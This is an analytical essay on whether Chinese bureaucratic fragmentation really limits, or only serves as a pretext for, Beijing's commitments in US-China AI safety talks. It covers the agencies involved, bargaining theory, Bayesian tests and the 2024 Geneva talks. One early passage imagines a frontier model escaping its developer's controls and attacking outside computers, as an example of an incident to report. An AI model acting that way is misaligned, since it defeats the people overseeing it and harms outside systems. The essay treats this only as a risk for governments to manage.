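# Whether Chinese bureaucratic fragmentation in AI talks is real or tactical

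## Who handles AI policy in Beijing

China and the United States build the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems, and their governments have discussed the risks in official talks since 2024. Neither side has promised much. Analysts disagree about why China has promised little. Its negotiators may be unable to commit their government because authority over AI is fragmented, with many bodies in Beijing sharing it and none able to decide alone. Or Beijing may not want to commit itself and may find this fragmentation a convenient excuse. How much fragmentation explains depends on what each body does and who oversees it.

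### What Beijing could commit to

The hardest questions in the talks concern frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. A commitment could cover what happens before a company releases such a model. In the weakest version, the two governments would only exchange testing methods. In a stronger one, each would make its companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a pathogen, and hold back any model that failed. A government could also promise to warn the other quickly of a serious incident, such as a model escaping its developer's controls and attacking outside computers. Or it could limit access to the most powerful models. Such limits would matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which China has put at the center of its AI strategy.

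Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, said in November 2026 that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The two countries had also agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that Bessent had previewed guardrails in August to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

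How many agencies must approve a promise depends on its strength as well as its subject. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, considers binding agreements "with real teeth" probably out of reach for now and puts more hope in shared approaches to testing. A negotiator needs few permissions to describe how China tests models, but would need the agreement of regulators, industrial planners and probably the security services to promise that a Chinese company will withhold one.

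### The agencies and their limits

Foreign governments mostly meet the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA), which represents China in AI diplomacy. Its Department of Arms Control coordinates AI matters inside the ministry, and the department's chief holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs, according to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China when 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua. The ministry has less influence at home. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from the Asia Society, a US policy institute, judges that the MFA lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the agencies that manage AI. The ministry relies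 on outside scholars, many of them at Tsinghua University, for technical advice.

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) handles trade and export controls. It also takes part in the AI talks because the two governments held their September 2026 dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism. A MOFCOM spokesperson announced this in a single sentence, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Four days later, an MFA spokesperson said China was willing to keep talking, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Unlike the MFA, MOFCOM can restrict exports. But Asia Society notes that higher-ranking bodies can step in when a case involves strategic technology or national security.

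Rules for AI models come mainly from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, rather than from either ministry. The CAC has led on binding rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labeling of AI-made content. It also runs a system of mandatory registration and testing before deployment, so it would probably be the first agency asked to carry out a Chinese promise to test frontier models. Its testing, however, grew out of censorship. For most of the past five years, Sheehan writes, the CAC concentrated on "content security", meaning keeping a model's output within the party's controls on online speech. Testing whether a model could help someone attack a power grid requires different methods.

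The CAC had little technical competence at first. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) recounts that in early meetings with companies about their algorithms, CAC representatives reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details". That evidence is now old. In September 2025, two bodies under the CAC, the standards committee TC260 and the cybersecurity response center CNCERT, published the second version of a national AI risk framework, which covers nuclear, biological and chemical misuse as well as loss of human control. TC260 has since created an AI safety working group that is helping to turn the framework into technical standards.

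The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the planning agency, a "super ministry" with significant power over funding. It entered AI policy through computing infrastructure. After ChatGPT exposed how far China trailed the United States, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Its public role has grown too. In July 2026 it led other departments in issuing a plan for international cooperation on AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). *信息量密集！围绕人工智能 多部门最新部署* (陈, 2026), a round-up of ministry statements from the state broadcaster, lists further NDRC plans to speed up work on a national AI law and build systems for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Asia Society is skeptical that the NDRC could judge a frontier model. The commission is not mainly a technical agency,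 and its AI work centers on data centers and industrial policy.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses of AI. Research and standards bodies under it, notably the think tank CAICT, test and certify AI products and do much of the technical work behind the CAC's regulations. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that an MIIT vice minister presented the country's progress at an August 2026 press conference, where officials counted nearly 200 key AI standards. MIIT co-signs the CAC's rules and also issues its own jointly with other agencies. Its *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* lists the CAC, the NDRC, MOFCOM and several other bodies as co-authors. The main approval, clearance for generative AI services, comes from the CAC rather than MIIT.

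The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) once had a more central role in AI policy. It probably led the drafting of China's 2017 national AI plan, and its expert committees wrote early principles on AI ethics. Since a reorganization in 2023, it has concentrated on research strategy and funding, and its officials compare it to the White House science office. It advises the leadership on where the technology is heading but now influences regulation only indirectly. MIIT took the lead when MOST's own proposal for mandatory ethics reviews became a final rule in 2025.

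The security bodies are less visible. The Ministry of Public Security polices network security and cybercrime, and its work overlaps with the CAC's. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. Both ministries would probably hold information that matters for an incident warning, but foreign diplomats don't usually deal with either. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) follows commercial AI through its own science and technology commission, which since 2018 has run local teams that look for civilian breakthroughs and connect them to military users. The MFA and MOFCOM have no authority over this arrangement, which Asia Society describes as a parallel channel that carries military assessments upward without going through the civilian ministries.

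The MFA or MOFCOM might, for example, negotiate a promise to keep a powerful open-weight model from public release. But the CAC clears AI services, MIIT and the NDRC look after the industry that the promise would burden, and the security ministries and the PLA would have views on the model's danger and perhaps its usefulness. Asia Society finds no single body that both specializes in frontier-model risk and has authority across these fields.

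### From ministry to party commission to Xi Jinping

The ministries and the CAC all report to commissions of the Communist Party, each of which directs policy in one field under a senior leader. Some agencies are nearly the same organization as their commission. The CAC doubles as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping used to chair and which his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs now. MOST serves as the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission under Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, whose government portfolio also includes the NDRC. The related body for the MFA is the Central Foreign Affairs Commission. Xi chairs the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, and Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent's usual counterpart in economic talks, runs its office. The PLA answers to the party's Central Military Commission, also under Xi, so he is the only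 person with authority over both the civilian and military sides. Ministries and agencies write most of the detailed rules, while the bodies above them give political direction and approval. Sheehan concluded in 2023 that Xi set the direction of AI policy and served as the final backstop but did not manage the details, as he had done with COVID controls.

### What the record shows and what analysts infer

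Much of this picture rests on public documents. Regulations name the bodies that issue them, the party announces which ministry houses which commission, and spokespeople speak under their own names. The NDRC's role in one large program is also documented. In its August 2025 "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy, the State Council, China's cabinet, directs the NDRC to "strengthen overall coordination" (translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University).

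Beijing has never formalized or announced the NDRC's wider role of coordinating all AI policy. Sheehan infers it from conversations and indirect signs. The best sign is that since mid-2023 the NDRC has appeared as the second signatory on key regulations, right after the lead author. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice chair leads a working group drawn from across the government, but could not confirm it and does not know how effective the arrangement is. This uncertainty matters because Beijing already has a way to form a common position on AI before it meets the Americans if the NDRC can settle disputes between ministries, but not if it merely circulates drafts.

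Claims about personal influence are weaker still. He Lifeng once ran the NDRC and a protégé of his runs it now, which suggests that he still has influence there, although the agency is formally in Ding's portfolio. Sheehan describes these ties but acknowledges that he doesn't know their overall effect. Some dotted lines on his organization charts show formal control that isn't exercised in practice, while others show practical control without formal authority. He also warns that parts of his account of internal rivalries are informed speculation.

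Asia Society goes further and calls the system "fragmented by design", arguing that Xi has balanced the portfolios of senior leaders instead of giving the whole AI agenda to one chain of command. The overlap between portfolios is documented, but Asia Society infers that Xi intended it. The overlap could also have arisen because AI touches so many fields that every ministry has some claim to it.

### Expertise, authority and contact with Americans

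Even a well-coordinated government would need people who can both judge a model and decide what to do about it. Asia Society argues that the knowledge to test frontier models and the power to act on the results tend to belong to different people, which it calls the expertise-authority gap. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, is skilled at evaluating models, and in July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks with the consultancy Concordia AI. It also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network that China presented in 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. But the network does no testing itself, and neither it nor the laboratory has formal authority to negotiate. If the laboratory found a dangerous ability in a Chinese model, it could report this, but other bodies would have to decide whether to keep the model on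 the market and whether to tell the US government.

The United States also has a gap between expertise and authority. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the government's deepest expertise in testing frontier models, but it works through voluntary agreements with companies and cannot stop a release. Such a gap alone therefore cannot explain why Chinese negotiators in particular hold back.

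Sheehan also argues that the people best placed to talk to Americans often have little power in the Chinese system, while powerful people often have little experience of such talks or little wish to join them. The CAC is the clearest example of a powerful body with this problem. It has close access to Xi through Cai Qi, and it knows more than any ministry about how China tests models in practice. But it is a party body focused mostly on domestic matters, and as far as Sheehan knows, it has seldom dealt with foreign officials on technical or regulatory questions. He would have it lead a working group on testing, with the NDRC or the MFA leading the delegation as a whole. He would also like more party commissions to take part in the talks, because they hold the power. The Central Foreign Affairs Commission has already done so once, in 2024.

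## The two readings and the evidence that would separate them

On the constraint reading, fragmentation limits what Chinese negotiators can discuss, promise and carry out. On the tactical reading, Beijing could overcome the fragmentation but uses it as a reason not to commit itself. American negotiators who believed the constraint reading would put the agencies that test models in contact early and begin with promises that need few approvals. If the tactical reading is right, that approach would reward delay, and they would do better to make sure Beijing loses something by refusing.

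### Why Chinese negotiators might be unable to commit

The constraint reading draws on "fragmented authoritarianism", an account of Chinese politics that long predates the AI talks. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg set it out in *Policy Making in China* (1988), and Lieberthal and David Lampton developed it in the edited volume *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision-Making in Post-Mao China* (1992). The party permits no organized opposition, but its government does not run on simple commands. A ministry cannot give orders to another of the same rank, so a policy that needs several ministries moves only when they strike a bargain or someone above them all steps in.

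Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, applied this account to AI, using Chinese documents and fieldwork in China. Zeng found that local governments had moved before the national AI plan of July 2017, which many foreign observers had taken for a command from the top. In 2015 and 2016, 14 provinces announced 20 AI plans of their own, and some later relabeled existing plans as responses to Beijing's call. Zeng concludes that foreigners vastly exaggerate Beijing's capacity to coordinate domestic actors toward a single strategic goal. This evidence is about provinces competing for money, so it bears only indirectly on the talks. A mayor who wants an AI industrial park cannot stop the MFA from promising to report an accident, but local interests would matter more if Beijing promised to restrain a company that a city depends on for growth.

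Lee Jones and Shahar Hameiri extended the argument to foreign policy in their 2021 book *Fractured China*. According to Summers's review, they reject the habit of treating the Chinese state as a single well-coordinated actor abroad and describe how domestic agencies acquire international roles. The CAC, which works mostly at home, would have to take on such a role if China made a promise on model testing.

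Applied to the AI talks, the argument is that a serious promise about frontier models touches the powers of several bodies, and the ministries that negotiate cannot give orders to the others. Xi can, but his attention is limited, and an order from him does not create a procedure for acting on test results or supply people who can test a model. So the negotiators sometimes have to pass up a promise that Beijing would be glad to make. But if Beijing never wanted the promise, the fragmentation may be real without being the reason the negotiators passed it up.

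Asia Society comes closest to stating the whole argument. It lists five functions that a government must combine to negotiate about frontier models: technical evaluation, national-security review, a grasp of the consequences for industry, diplomatic coordination and political authorization. No institution in either country combines them. Its main claim is that a leader's endorsement of talks "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize the next steps. Asia Society regards mistrust and strategic competition as fundamental, and uses fragmentation only to explain why political will, where it exists, may still fail to produce cooperation.

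Xi has spent more than a decade trying to change the system that Lieberthal and his colleagues described. The review essay *China's Governance in the New Era of Xi Jinping* presents his goal as replacing fragmented authoritarianism with "fused authoritarianism". Tsang and Cheung, in a book on his rule, examine how he seized personal control of the foreign policy apparatus. Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, finds a similar trend in AI. Beijing long left much of the work to provinces and companies, but since 2022 it has coordinated more tightly, partly because US export controls cut off the foreign supplies that the looser approach relied on. In July 2025 Xi publicly rebuked local governments for reckless investment in strategic industries.

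Bartley settles on a hybrid in which looser bargaining persists where growth and markets dominate, while the party asserts direct control over technologies it considers strategically vital. Frontier AI is plainly one of those technologies, so Bartley's account counts against the constraint reading on AI. However, direct control does not guarantee results. Beijing set a target of 70 percent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2025, and Xi promised to "mobilise all means" in the technology contest, yet estimates in 2024 put the figure at 30 percent. Bartley notes that local governments pursued economic gains at the expense of the center's security goals. But the shortfall is weak evidence of poor coordination, because technical difficulty and foreign export controls must also explain much of it.

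Zhuoran Li writes in The Diplomat that even Xi cannot fully implement his policy preferences. In the AI talks, the more specific problem may be his limited time. Centralization could weaken the negotiators even as it strengthens the state, because the more authority Xi takes from ministers, the more questions only he can settle. He has to divide his attention among Taiwan, the economy, the army and matters such as a protocol for testing AI models.

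### Why Beijing might prefer not to commit

Few analysts state the tactical reading of the AI talks outright in print, so the case for it has to draw on related subjects. It starts from the claim that Xi can overrule any agency. A commitment on frontier models or military AI would somewhat limit China's freedom to catch up with the United States, while just taking part in talks improves its reputation. Foreigners also know too little about the system's inner workings to tell a blocked negotiator from one told to stall. Beijing could therefore send ministries with little domestic power, let them explain that they must consult other bodies, and never arrange the consultation. It would not even have to give this excuse if the makeup of the delegation made it obvious.

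Monique Taylor and Jeremy Garlick make the closest general argument for the tactical reading in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation*. They call Xi's system "flexible authoritarianism", in which the leadership sets broad goals and ministries, state companies and the military choose their own methods within unwritten limits. In their view, apparent inconsistencies in Chinese foreign policy are often deliberate and serve to disorient rivals. They cite the South China Sea, where the military and coastguard surprise other states with unpredictable moves while the goal stays the same. But the tactical reading of the AI talks requires agencies to conveniently fail to act, which these surprising moves make more plausible but don't demonstrate.

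On military AI, the statement closest to the tactical reading comes from Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In his 2022 CSIS paper, *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, he disclosed that the Chinese military had twice refused to put AI on the agenda of defense talks, while prominent Chinese figures kept calling for dialogue. Allen acknowledges that the foreign ministry cannot easily speak for the military. But he also asks what incentive China has to engage when it already gains a good reputation from calling for dialogue, with none of the drawbacks of taking part. His argument gives the tactical reading a motive, but he does not claim that Beijing keeps the ministry and the military apart for this purpose.

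Richard Solomon's RAND study of China's political talks with the United States between 1967 and 1984 found that Chinese officials manage negotiations as a careful progression of well-defined stages, according to the abstract at Menrva Books. Negotiators that disciplined seem unlikely to let internal confusion decide the outcome by accident. But the study is old, and it covers high-level talks about normalizing relations, which probably depended on far fewer technical agencies than an AI agreement would.

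Beijing has other ways to avoid a commitment, such as defining terms narrowly, so it has less need to use bureaucratic fragmentation as an excuse. Breaking Defense reports that China counts a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and cannot be shut off once it is running. This definition lets Beijing support a ban that would not cover the vast majority of systems any military might want.

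### Tied hands in bargaining

Negotiators everywhere cite constraints at home, and bargaining theory explains why this can help them. The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two parties often have a range of possible agreements that both would prefer to no agreement. Each knows that the other would rather give way than lose the deal, so the situation alone doesn't determine which agreement they reach. If one party makes itself unable to concede, the other has to choose between that party's terms and no deal. This is the paradox that "weakness is often strength". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls seeing it borne out during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

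*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (Putnam 1988) models every international negotiation more fully, as two games. Negotiators bargain with each other at Level I, and each needs approval at home at Level II. Putnam calls this approval ratification, whether or not anyone formally votes. Government agencies can ratify, and the country need not be a democracy. In Japan in 1930, for example, the prevailing reading of the constitution gave the military a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. A negotiator's win-set contains all the Level I agreements that would win approval at home, and a deal is possible only where the two win-sets overlap. A small win-set can help a negotiator get better terms, because the other side cannot push past what the negotiator's home constituency will accept, but it also raises the risk that the talks will break down.

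Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two governments are discussing how many days' notice each must give before one of its companies releases a powerful open-weight model. The Americans want as many as possible and will accept no fewer than 15. The Chinese want as few as possible, and the agencies in Beijing would accept up to 40. Both sides could therefore accept any figure from 15 to 40. If the Chinese delegation convinces the Americans that its agencies will accept no more than 20, the agreed figure must fall between 15 and 20, and China has improved its terms. If the delegation insists on no more than 10, there is no agreement.

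On the tactical reading, the Chinese delegation cites bureaucratic fragmentation to avoid any agreement. A delegation doing this will name an impossible limit or refuse to name one, and will find a new obstacle whenever the Americans make a concession. If it only wants better terms, it will name a limit the other side can accept and sign once that limit is met. Hard bargaining that ends in a signed agreement would therefore not be evidence for the tactical reading.

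China's agencies are poorly suited to the first use. Schelling's argument holds only if the other side can see that a negotiator is unable to concede. American presidents can exploit the Senate because everyone can see its rules, and during the Panama Canal negotiations the US secretary of state repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. Nobody outside Beijing can see where the CAC, the NDRC and the security ministries each stand, and the Americans know that Xi could overrule them, so a Chinese negotiator would struggle to prove that the limit was firm. Secrecy matters less to a government that wants no agreement, because it loses nothing if the Americans doubt the limit but cannot disprove it.

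Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government could keep its promise but chooses not to, from involuntary defection, in which the negotiator meant the promise but could not get it ratified. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which has happened, and Putnam warns that a strategic negotiator might pass off a voluntary defection as an involuntary one. Negotiators have some reason not to do this, because those who have shown that they can deliver find it easier to strike deals. Beijing negotiates on AI through the same channel it uses for trade, where it needs Washington to believe its promises about tariffs and rare earths, and looking unable to deliver would make those promises less credible.

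### Mixed motives and plain disagreement

On the combined reading, the fragmentation is real and the leadership leaves it in place partly because it is useful. Asia Society's description of the system as "fragmented by design" fits this reading, but the benefit it describes is domestic: overlapping agencies check one another's authority. Zeng describes other domestic benefits. In Zeng's account, Beijing keeps its AI slogans vague so that local officials can fit them to their own interests. Leaving experiments to local governments also gives central leaders what Zeng, quoting the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, calls "welcome scapegoats in cases of failure".

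None of this shows that Xi values fragmentation for its effect on foreigners, and his motive matters for predicting what he will do. If he keeps the agencies divided to protect his own position, uniting them would put that position at some risk, which he might accept for a valuable enough agreement. If he keeps them divided to frustrate Washington, a better American offer would only lead him to raise another obstacle.

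The simplest rival explanation is open disagreement, in which talks fail because the two governments want different things and say so. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) gives this explanation, attributing the limits of the May 2026 summit to rivalry over chips, different philosophies of governance and Washington's determination to keep its lead. It treats Bessent's plan to put "U.S. values" on AI models and spread them abroad as an attempt to write the rules for everyone. It does not cite divisions among Chinese agencies as a cause.

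Much the same is true of the reasons given by Jin, an analyst cited in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Jin says China refused to sign the declaration in February 2026 because it needs room to develop military AI and because any rules would be difficult to verify. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* adds the psychological reason that a government may think less of a proposal simply because an adversary made it.

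Chinese authors have little incentive to publish either reading, because the constraint reading portrays their government as unable to act and the tactical reading portrays it as insincere. Zeng writes frankly about poor coordination, but in industrial policy rather than diplomacy. So the fact that Chinese commentary on the talks doesn't discuss bureaucracy is weak evidence that bureaucracy doesn't matter.

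### Five tests

The four explanations predict different things, at least in their pure forms.

| Test | Constraint reading | Tactical reading | Combined reading | Open disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does fragmentation cost Beijing things it wants? | Yes, repeatedly | Rarely | Sometimes, and leaders tolerate it | No |
| Do the same agencies act quickly at home? | No, unless one agency clearly leads | Yes | Yes, on priorities | No prediction |
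| Does a leader's decision remove the obstacle, and do agencies then carry it out? | It removes the obstacle, but execution lags | Yes to both, when the leader means it | Execution depends on pressure from the top | Leaders back the refusal, so no such decision comes |
| Does the obstacle appear only on unwelcome subjects? | No, it appears wherever many agencies have a say | Yes | More often there, but elsewhere too | Yes, and Beijing says the subject is unwelcome |
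| Does Beijing give other, open reasons when it refuses? | Sometimes | Seldom | Sometimes | Nearly always |

Damage to Beijing's own interests is the strongest sign of a real constraint, because few governments would fake paralysis that hurts them. But such damage can be hard to establish, as with Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip. By May 2026 the US Commerce Department had reportedly approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, each of which could buy up to 75,000 chips, but Nvidia had not delivered any. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee, who studies the Chinese economy, writes that Beijing had slow-walked earlier purchases amid an internal debate. Security hawks feared dependence on American technology, while China's top AI companies wanted the computing power. On this account, division among officials was depriving China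 of valuable computing power.

Fudan University instead describes the delay as deliberate policy. Washington demanded a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which heightened Chinese fears of tampering. Domestic suppliers already accounted for more than 41 percent of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025. Both accounts fit the delay, and both may be partly right. To attribute the delay to fragmentation, one would need to know that the leadership wanted the chips and could not get its agencies to allow them in, because an undecided leadership would have produced the same delay.

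The speed of domestic rulemaking shows that the agencies can coordinate, which weakens the constraint reading somewhat. But a Chinese regulator can issue a draft, revise it after complaints and enforce the final rule loosely. Putnam points out that neither side can change an international agreement at home without reopening the talks. An agency that tolerates a domestic rule may therefore resist promising Washington the same thing, especially if Americans could check compliance. The fairest comparison is between how the agencies treat the same subject, such as testing for biological misuse, as a Chinese standard and as an item in the talks.

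A promise made possible by Xi's endorsement does little by itself to separate the constraint reading from the tactical one, because he can overrule his agencies under both. What happens after the promise is more informative. Asia Society's account implies that the work will stall for lack of people and institutions able to do it. A failure to deliver would not be unusual. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *A World Safe for Autocracy* describes gaps between Beijing's stated commitments and its behavior on matters from environmental regulation to trade, where local governments, industries and party factions contest implementation.

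Because a government can also disguise a choice as incapacity, the leadership's response to a failure matters more than the failure itself. Taylor and Garlick recount the case of CEFC, a private company that was supposed to promote Chinese interests in the Czech Republic. After its senior figures were accused of corruption and it failed to finance agreed investments, a state-owned company replaced it as China's agent there. If agencies neglected an AI commitment that Xi had endorsed, a comparable repair might be a new lead agency to coordinate the others. Repeated neglect with no attempt at repair would favor the tactical reading.

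It is hard to tell whether the obstacle appears only on unwelcome subjects, because the subjects Beijing dislikes often involve many agencies. The Freeman Spogli Institute finds that concessions become harder the more an issue matters to the party's legitimacy at home, and that Beijing can be more flexible on peripheral issues such as UN peacekeeping. More powerful bodies probably claim a say in the important issues too, so a refusal on a sensitive subject fits both readings.

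The useful cases are those where Beijing welcomes a complex subject or dislikes a simple one. If it moves quickly on a welcome subject that involves a dozen ministries, the number of ministries cannot be much of an obstacle, and fragmentation cannot explain a refusal to discuss an unwelcome subject that one body controls. The PLA's refusal to discuss its own use of AI comes close to the second case, because the PLA itself had authority over the subject.

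Public objections from Beijing count against the tactical reading, since a government willing to state its reasons for refusing has less need to use fragmentation as an excuse. After the Geneva talks of May 2024, for example, Chinese representatives rebuked Washington over "restrictions and pressure" on AI, according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024). Such objections are weaker evidence about the constraint reading, because a government whose ministries cannot agree may prefer announcing an objection of principle to admitting the disagreement. Outsiders also depend heavily on readouts, the summaries that each government publishes of a meeting, and these show what a government wants others to think its reasons were.

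### Weighing the evidence with numbers

No single test is decisive, so an analyst has to combine several observations. Under Bayes' rule, the analyst starts with the odds between the two explanations and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each observation. The ratio is the probability of the observation if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. An observation that is equally likely under both explanations has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however striking it may look.

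The following numbers are illustrative. Start with even odds between the constraint and tactical readings. Suppose that China fails to take up a technical exchange it had itself requested. An analyst gives this a probability of 0.6 under the constraint reading and 0.2 under the tactical reading, so it favors the constraint reading by 3 to 1. Chinese regulators then introduce the tests in question at home within a few months, which the analyst gives a probability of 0.4 under the constraint reading and 0.7 under the tactical reading. The combined result is:

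1/1 × 0.6/0.2 × 0.4/0.7 = 12/7

Odds of 12 to 7 correspond to a probability of 12/19, or about 63 percent, for the constraint reading. If the missed exchange favors that reading by 2 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, the odds fall to 8 to 7 and the probability to about 53 percent. No one knows Chinese decision-making well enough to defend one ratio over the other, yet the choice determines whether the result is a moderate lean or close to even. The multiplication also assumes that the observations are independent under each reading, so two newspaper reports based on the same official source should count once. The exercise is useful mainly because it requires an analyst to state what each reading predicts, preferably before looking at the evidence.

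The method weakens further when both readings can be true, because the calculation assumes that exactly one of them is. The 63 percent is therefore not the share of China's reluctance that fragmentation explains. An analyst can add the combined reading as a third possibility, but it can then come out ahead without being the best predictor of either observation. If each of the three starts at one third, and the combined reading gives the two observations probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, it ends at about 44 percent, compared with 35 percent for the constraint reading and 21 percent for the tactical reading, because it fits both observations fairly well. Its supporters should therefore have to make definite predictions, for instance that Beijing will unite its agencies on a subject once the gain from an agreement is large enough.

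An agreement also requires both a government that wants to make it and agencies that can carry it out. If both are missing, supplying only one would not produce an agreement, so the lack of an agreement is weak evidence of which matters more. The best evidence comes from cases in which Beijing plainly wanted an agreement, because a failure on the Chinese side is then much harder to blame on reluctance.

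## The Geneva talks of May 2024

The Chinese and American governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Six Chinese bodies sent officials, but the meeting offers limited evidence of whether fragmentation holds Chinese negotiators back. The Americans had told reporters in advance that they expected no agreement, and the Chinese delegation never had to show whether it could make one.

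### What each government wanted

The talks grew out of the November 2023 summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping at Woodside, near San Francisco. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, believes that Xi and Foreign Minister Wang Yi were convinced in principle that AI required some cooperation, and that they authorized the effort. But he thought they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

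Washington defined the meeting narrowly. *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (Han, 2024) quotes a US official who described it as an exchange of views on technical risks, with no joint statement to follow. The official said the meeting would not promote technical collaboration or joint frontier research. American policies to protect technology were "not up for negotiation", although Washington was open to a channel for discussing them.

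Before the delegations met, Washington ruled out joint development of AI and refused to bargain over its export controls on advanced chips, which left little to discuss that Beijing wanted. The Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, had predicted a month earlier that Beijing would prefer to talk about developing AI cooperatively. Beijing also wanted relief from the chip controls, which Washington had introduced in October 2022 and added to a year later.

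Beijing could still gain from attending. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Han that China hoped to gain insight and influence and to look like a responsible power. The tactical reading relies on a motive of this kind. But a concern for reputation doesn't set Beijing apart, because a second US official gave Han much the same reason for American participation. The official said Washington's approach to safe AI would be more credible with the rest of the world "if we're seen as engaging seriously" with China. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that either government may have reasons to talk but do nothing.

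### Who came and who led

Before the meeting, both Han and Dou, of the Washington Post, reported that officials from the MFA and the NDRC would represent China. Afterwards the White House listed six bodies: the MFA, MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the office of the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. The MFA's readout lists the same six.

The difference between the lists is poor evidence of a struggle over seats, because Beijing may have added agencies late, or the American official who briefed reporters may have mentioned only the main participants. Perhaps more interestingly, the NDRC was the only domestic agency in the early reports, which fits Sheehan's inference that the leadership had asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries.

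A wide delegation is about equally likely whether the fragmentation is real or tactical. Beijing may have needed these agencies in the room because the MFA could not speak for them, or it may have wanted a group in which nobody could commit the others. The United States also sent a mixed delegation, with officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

The choice of agencies is slightly more informative, and it counts modestly against the tactical reading. A government looking for an excuse would do better to send the MFA alone, but Beijing also sent agencies with real power at home, including the CAC and the NDRC, and a party office with direct access to the leadership. Wang Yi headed both that office and the MFA, so two of the six bodies answered to him. The choice would be stronger evidence if the officials had been senior, but *Parsing the Inaugural China-US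 AI Talks* (2024), from the Singapore policy school RSIS, describes the participants on both sides as mid-level. Neither government named the people from the other five Chinese bodies.

MOFCOM did not attend, although Beijing's main complaint was about trade restrictions. The American side included the Commerce Department, which runs the US export controls. Beijing may have planned to protest the controls rather than negotiate over them, or it may have left that negotiation to other channels.

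Neither government listed its defense ministry among the participants. The Americans nevertheless planned to raise China's military use of AI, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that the meeting focused on military applications, but neither government's readout mentions the subject, and Zhao had not expected a substantive discussion of it. Since the Pentagon was also missing from the list, the PLA's absence is weak evidence that Beijing in particular was keeping military AI out of the talks.

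Yang Tao, head of the MFA's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, co-chaired the talks for China. The ministry's Department of Arms Control, which handles global negotiations on AI, did not lead. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, inferred after the talks that Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as a matter of relations with the United States, much like the two countries' climate talks, and treated AI safety as secondary.

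Fragmentation among agencies cannot explain this choice, because both departments belong to the same ministry. Wang Yi could have put the arms control department in charge without asking the CAC or the NDRC. The choice may have been routine, since the talks came out of a summit with an American president, but it suggests that detailed discussion of AI risk was not Beijing's priority.

### Which side brought the experts

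Analysts often blame the outcome on mismatched delegations. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander give a similar account and say the mismatch shifted the discussion toward politics and trade.

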